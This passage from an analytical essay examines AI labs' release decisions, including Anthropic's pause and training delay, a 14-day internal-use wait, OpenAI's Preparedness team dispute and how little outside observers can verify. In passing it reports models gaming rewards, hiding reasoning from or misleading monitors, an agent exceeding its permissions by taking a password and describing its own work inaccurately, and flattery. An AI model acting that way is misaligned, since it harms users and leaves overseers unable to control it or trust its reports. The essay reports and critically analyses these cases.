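The November pause is weaker evidence than a kept pledge would have been. The old commitment, as Williams and Freund describe it, would have applied at a stated point, even if the company disliked the result. Anthropic instead chose the moment, the models and the measures, and it will decide when the classifiers are good enough. Amodei's essay doesn't give a detection rate they must reach. If the company resumes releases in February, readers won't be able to tell whether the classifiers have improved enough or Anthropic has become unwilling to wait longer.

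Most of the evidence for the pause comes from the essay. The training delay has better support, because Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that the company's prospectus of 26 October mentioned a delay of "more than a month" to protect the new model's weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this critic believes Anthropic moved the date. But nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts.

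The pause on releases was also recent. Scripps News points out that Anthropic had kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. The latest, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Amodei did not say which launches he had postponed, so outsiders can't calculate how long any customer has waited.

#### The 14-day wait

The waiting period is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require a much longer wait and calls Anthropic's version an experiment. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

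That exemption is sensible, because a ban on using the new model to find its own flaws would defeat the rule's purpose. But it also makes the rule hard to check. Suppose a safety team uses the model to write a faster program for analysing training data, and a week later the team that builds new models adopts the program. The safety team's use was exempt, but the program helps make a future model more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay doesn't provide for anyone to check the 14 days or log which jobs used the model. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could do the checking if the company asked them to and gave them the logs.

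### What employees told Axios

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at the two companies. According to them, people disagreed about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some thought the control problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

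The sources' technical reasons were that models trained with rewards become better at getting the reward by cheating, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for their monitors. Employees also said they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

Two dozen sources are a lot for one article but a small fraction of the two companies' employees, and some of the people Axios spoke to were outsiders. "Many employees" could mean thirty or a thousand. Mills doesn't identify the sources' jobs, so a reader can't tell how many had seen the test results themselves.

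Some of the technical claims match what OpenAI has published, including its finding that GPT-6.2 Astra could evade monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. Both companies have also shown mathematical results from unreleased models. The claim that no available method can make these models safe enough to release has much less support, and the sources themselves disagreed about it.

In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denies that employees have these doubts. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed to the company's training delay. Anthropic is right that withholding a model doesn't end the risk. If a company never releases its strongest models, its staff may still use them for years, and the approval for internal use becomes the only one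 that matters.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and, according to Constantin, that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI doesn't dispute that arrangement, but it told The Next Web that it had "not disbanded" the team and that the research leaders for each subject all reported to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The Next Web, which had repeated the report without first asking OpenAI for comment, admitted that it should have asked.

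People still dispute whether specialists in several teams who share a boss count as one team. For release decisions, it matters more whether anyone still assesses the risks together. A biologist might tolerate a model's help with pathogens and a security expert might tolerate its hacking ability, but either could miss that it could help someone break into a laboratory and then use what is there. Jain could arrange for someone to look at such combinations, but the public statements don't show whether anyone does.

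Jain also explained the GPT-6.1 Astra decision six weeks later. Safety staff therefore still had some influence on releases after the reorganisation, though nobody can say whether the old team would have decided differently.

### The case against holding models back

#### Rivals continue

A developer that pauses can't make its competitors pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan, points out that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked just behind GPT-6 Astra on one index.

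This objection is stronger against Anthropic's pause than against OpenAI's decision. Anthropic was worried about misuse, and a person who wants to misuse a model can switch to another. OpenAI was worried about how GPT-6.1 Astra would behave toward its users, and a customer whose agent takes a password without asking is not helped by the availability of other companies' agents. A developer can therefore reasonably consider rivals' models when it assesses misuse, but those models don't justify releasing one that exceeds its permissions.

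The objection also depends on the rival's model being as dangerous as the one held back. A general index is a poor guide to this, since two models with similar average scores can differ greatly in how well they find security flaws.

#### Users lose benefits

A withheld model can't help anyone outside the company. GPT-6.1 Astra would have finished more tasks than its predecessor, and people who wanted that improvement had to wait seven weeks for GPT-6.2, a small loss for most of them. A longer pause on a model that finds dangerous software flaws could do much more harm, because defenders would have to work without it.

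Others oppose slowing down in general. CBS News quotes Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, dismissing warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, thinks that AI companies should manage the safety risks themselves and that the warnings are becoming a panic. His position does not appear to conflict with the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, in which a company managed the safety risks itself.

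Holding a model back also gives the developer an advantage, because its staff can use the model to write software and do research while customers and competitors have weaker tools. Anthropic's limits on internal use and its 14-day wait reduce this advantage a little. A company that paused only its public releases could present the pause as a sacrifice while the model helped it get further ahead of its competitors.

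#### Warnings as marketing

The blog Tech Trenches argues that AI companies' warnings advertise how powerful their products are, and that each warning in 2026 came shortly before or after a product launch or a financing event. Amodei published his first essay on slowing down ten days before the launch of Claude Opus 5.5, and his second eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The blogger concedes that he can't prove the timing was deliberate.

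The dates are weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic had many events that autumn. It launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, published its prospectus on 26 October, launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November and listed its shares on 19 November. Of the 80 days from 12 September to 30 November, 69 fell within eleven days of at least one of these events, so an essay published on a random day in that period would have had about an 86 per cent chance of seeming suspiciously timed.

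The share price doesn't settle the question either. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently did not see the delay as a disaster. But Tech Trenches notes that MSCI, a stock index compiler, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also mentions unconfirmed rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which may have affected the price.

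Freedom Bunker quotes other critics who suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. The prospectus is slight evidence against this, since it gave a security reason for the delay a month before the essay. The marketing theory also fits GPT-6.1 Astra poorly. Calling a model "too powerful to release" may impress customers, but it is hard to see how OpenAI gained by announcing that its new agent exceeded its permissions and described its own work inaccurately, particularly when the news had already leaked.

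A warning can be sincere and also help sales, so the company's motive is usually impossible to establish and often not worth arguing about. It is more useful to ask what the company gave up and whether outsiders can verify it. In its pause, Anthropic gave up an unknown number of launches and at least six weeks of training, but outsiders can verify very little of this.

### How much a few cases can show

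These cases became public because a former employee spoke about the Indian test, users noticed GPT-4o's flattery, and a newspaper learned of OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. When staff follow the procedure and nothing goes wrong, nobody has much reason to publish an account. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it published a detailed account of only the one that failed.

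Suppose Alder makes 40 release decisions in a year, and outsiders learn that one skipped the safety review. If every such lapse becomes public, Alder followed its procedure 39 times out of 40. If only one lapse in ten becomes public, the best guess is that Alder skipped the review ten times, or in a quarter of its decisions. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth, because they have no good estimate of how many lapses stay hidden.

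Near misses are even harder to count. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told Amodei they were concerned that, without the right safeguards, the company's next model could help people create bioweapons. The model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was days from release and came out that month. A warning so close to launch is a severe test of any release procedure. The public learned of this one through a journalist, and other models may have prompted similar warnings that no journalist heard about.

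A single case can disprove a general claim. The Indian test shows that a joint safety board doesn't guarantee a review before the public gets a model. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a planned launch over the model's behaviour, even when it has strong rivals. But counting such cases is a bad way to compare developers, because a company that publishes its mistakes will look worse than one that hides them.
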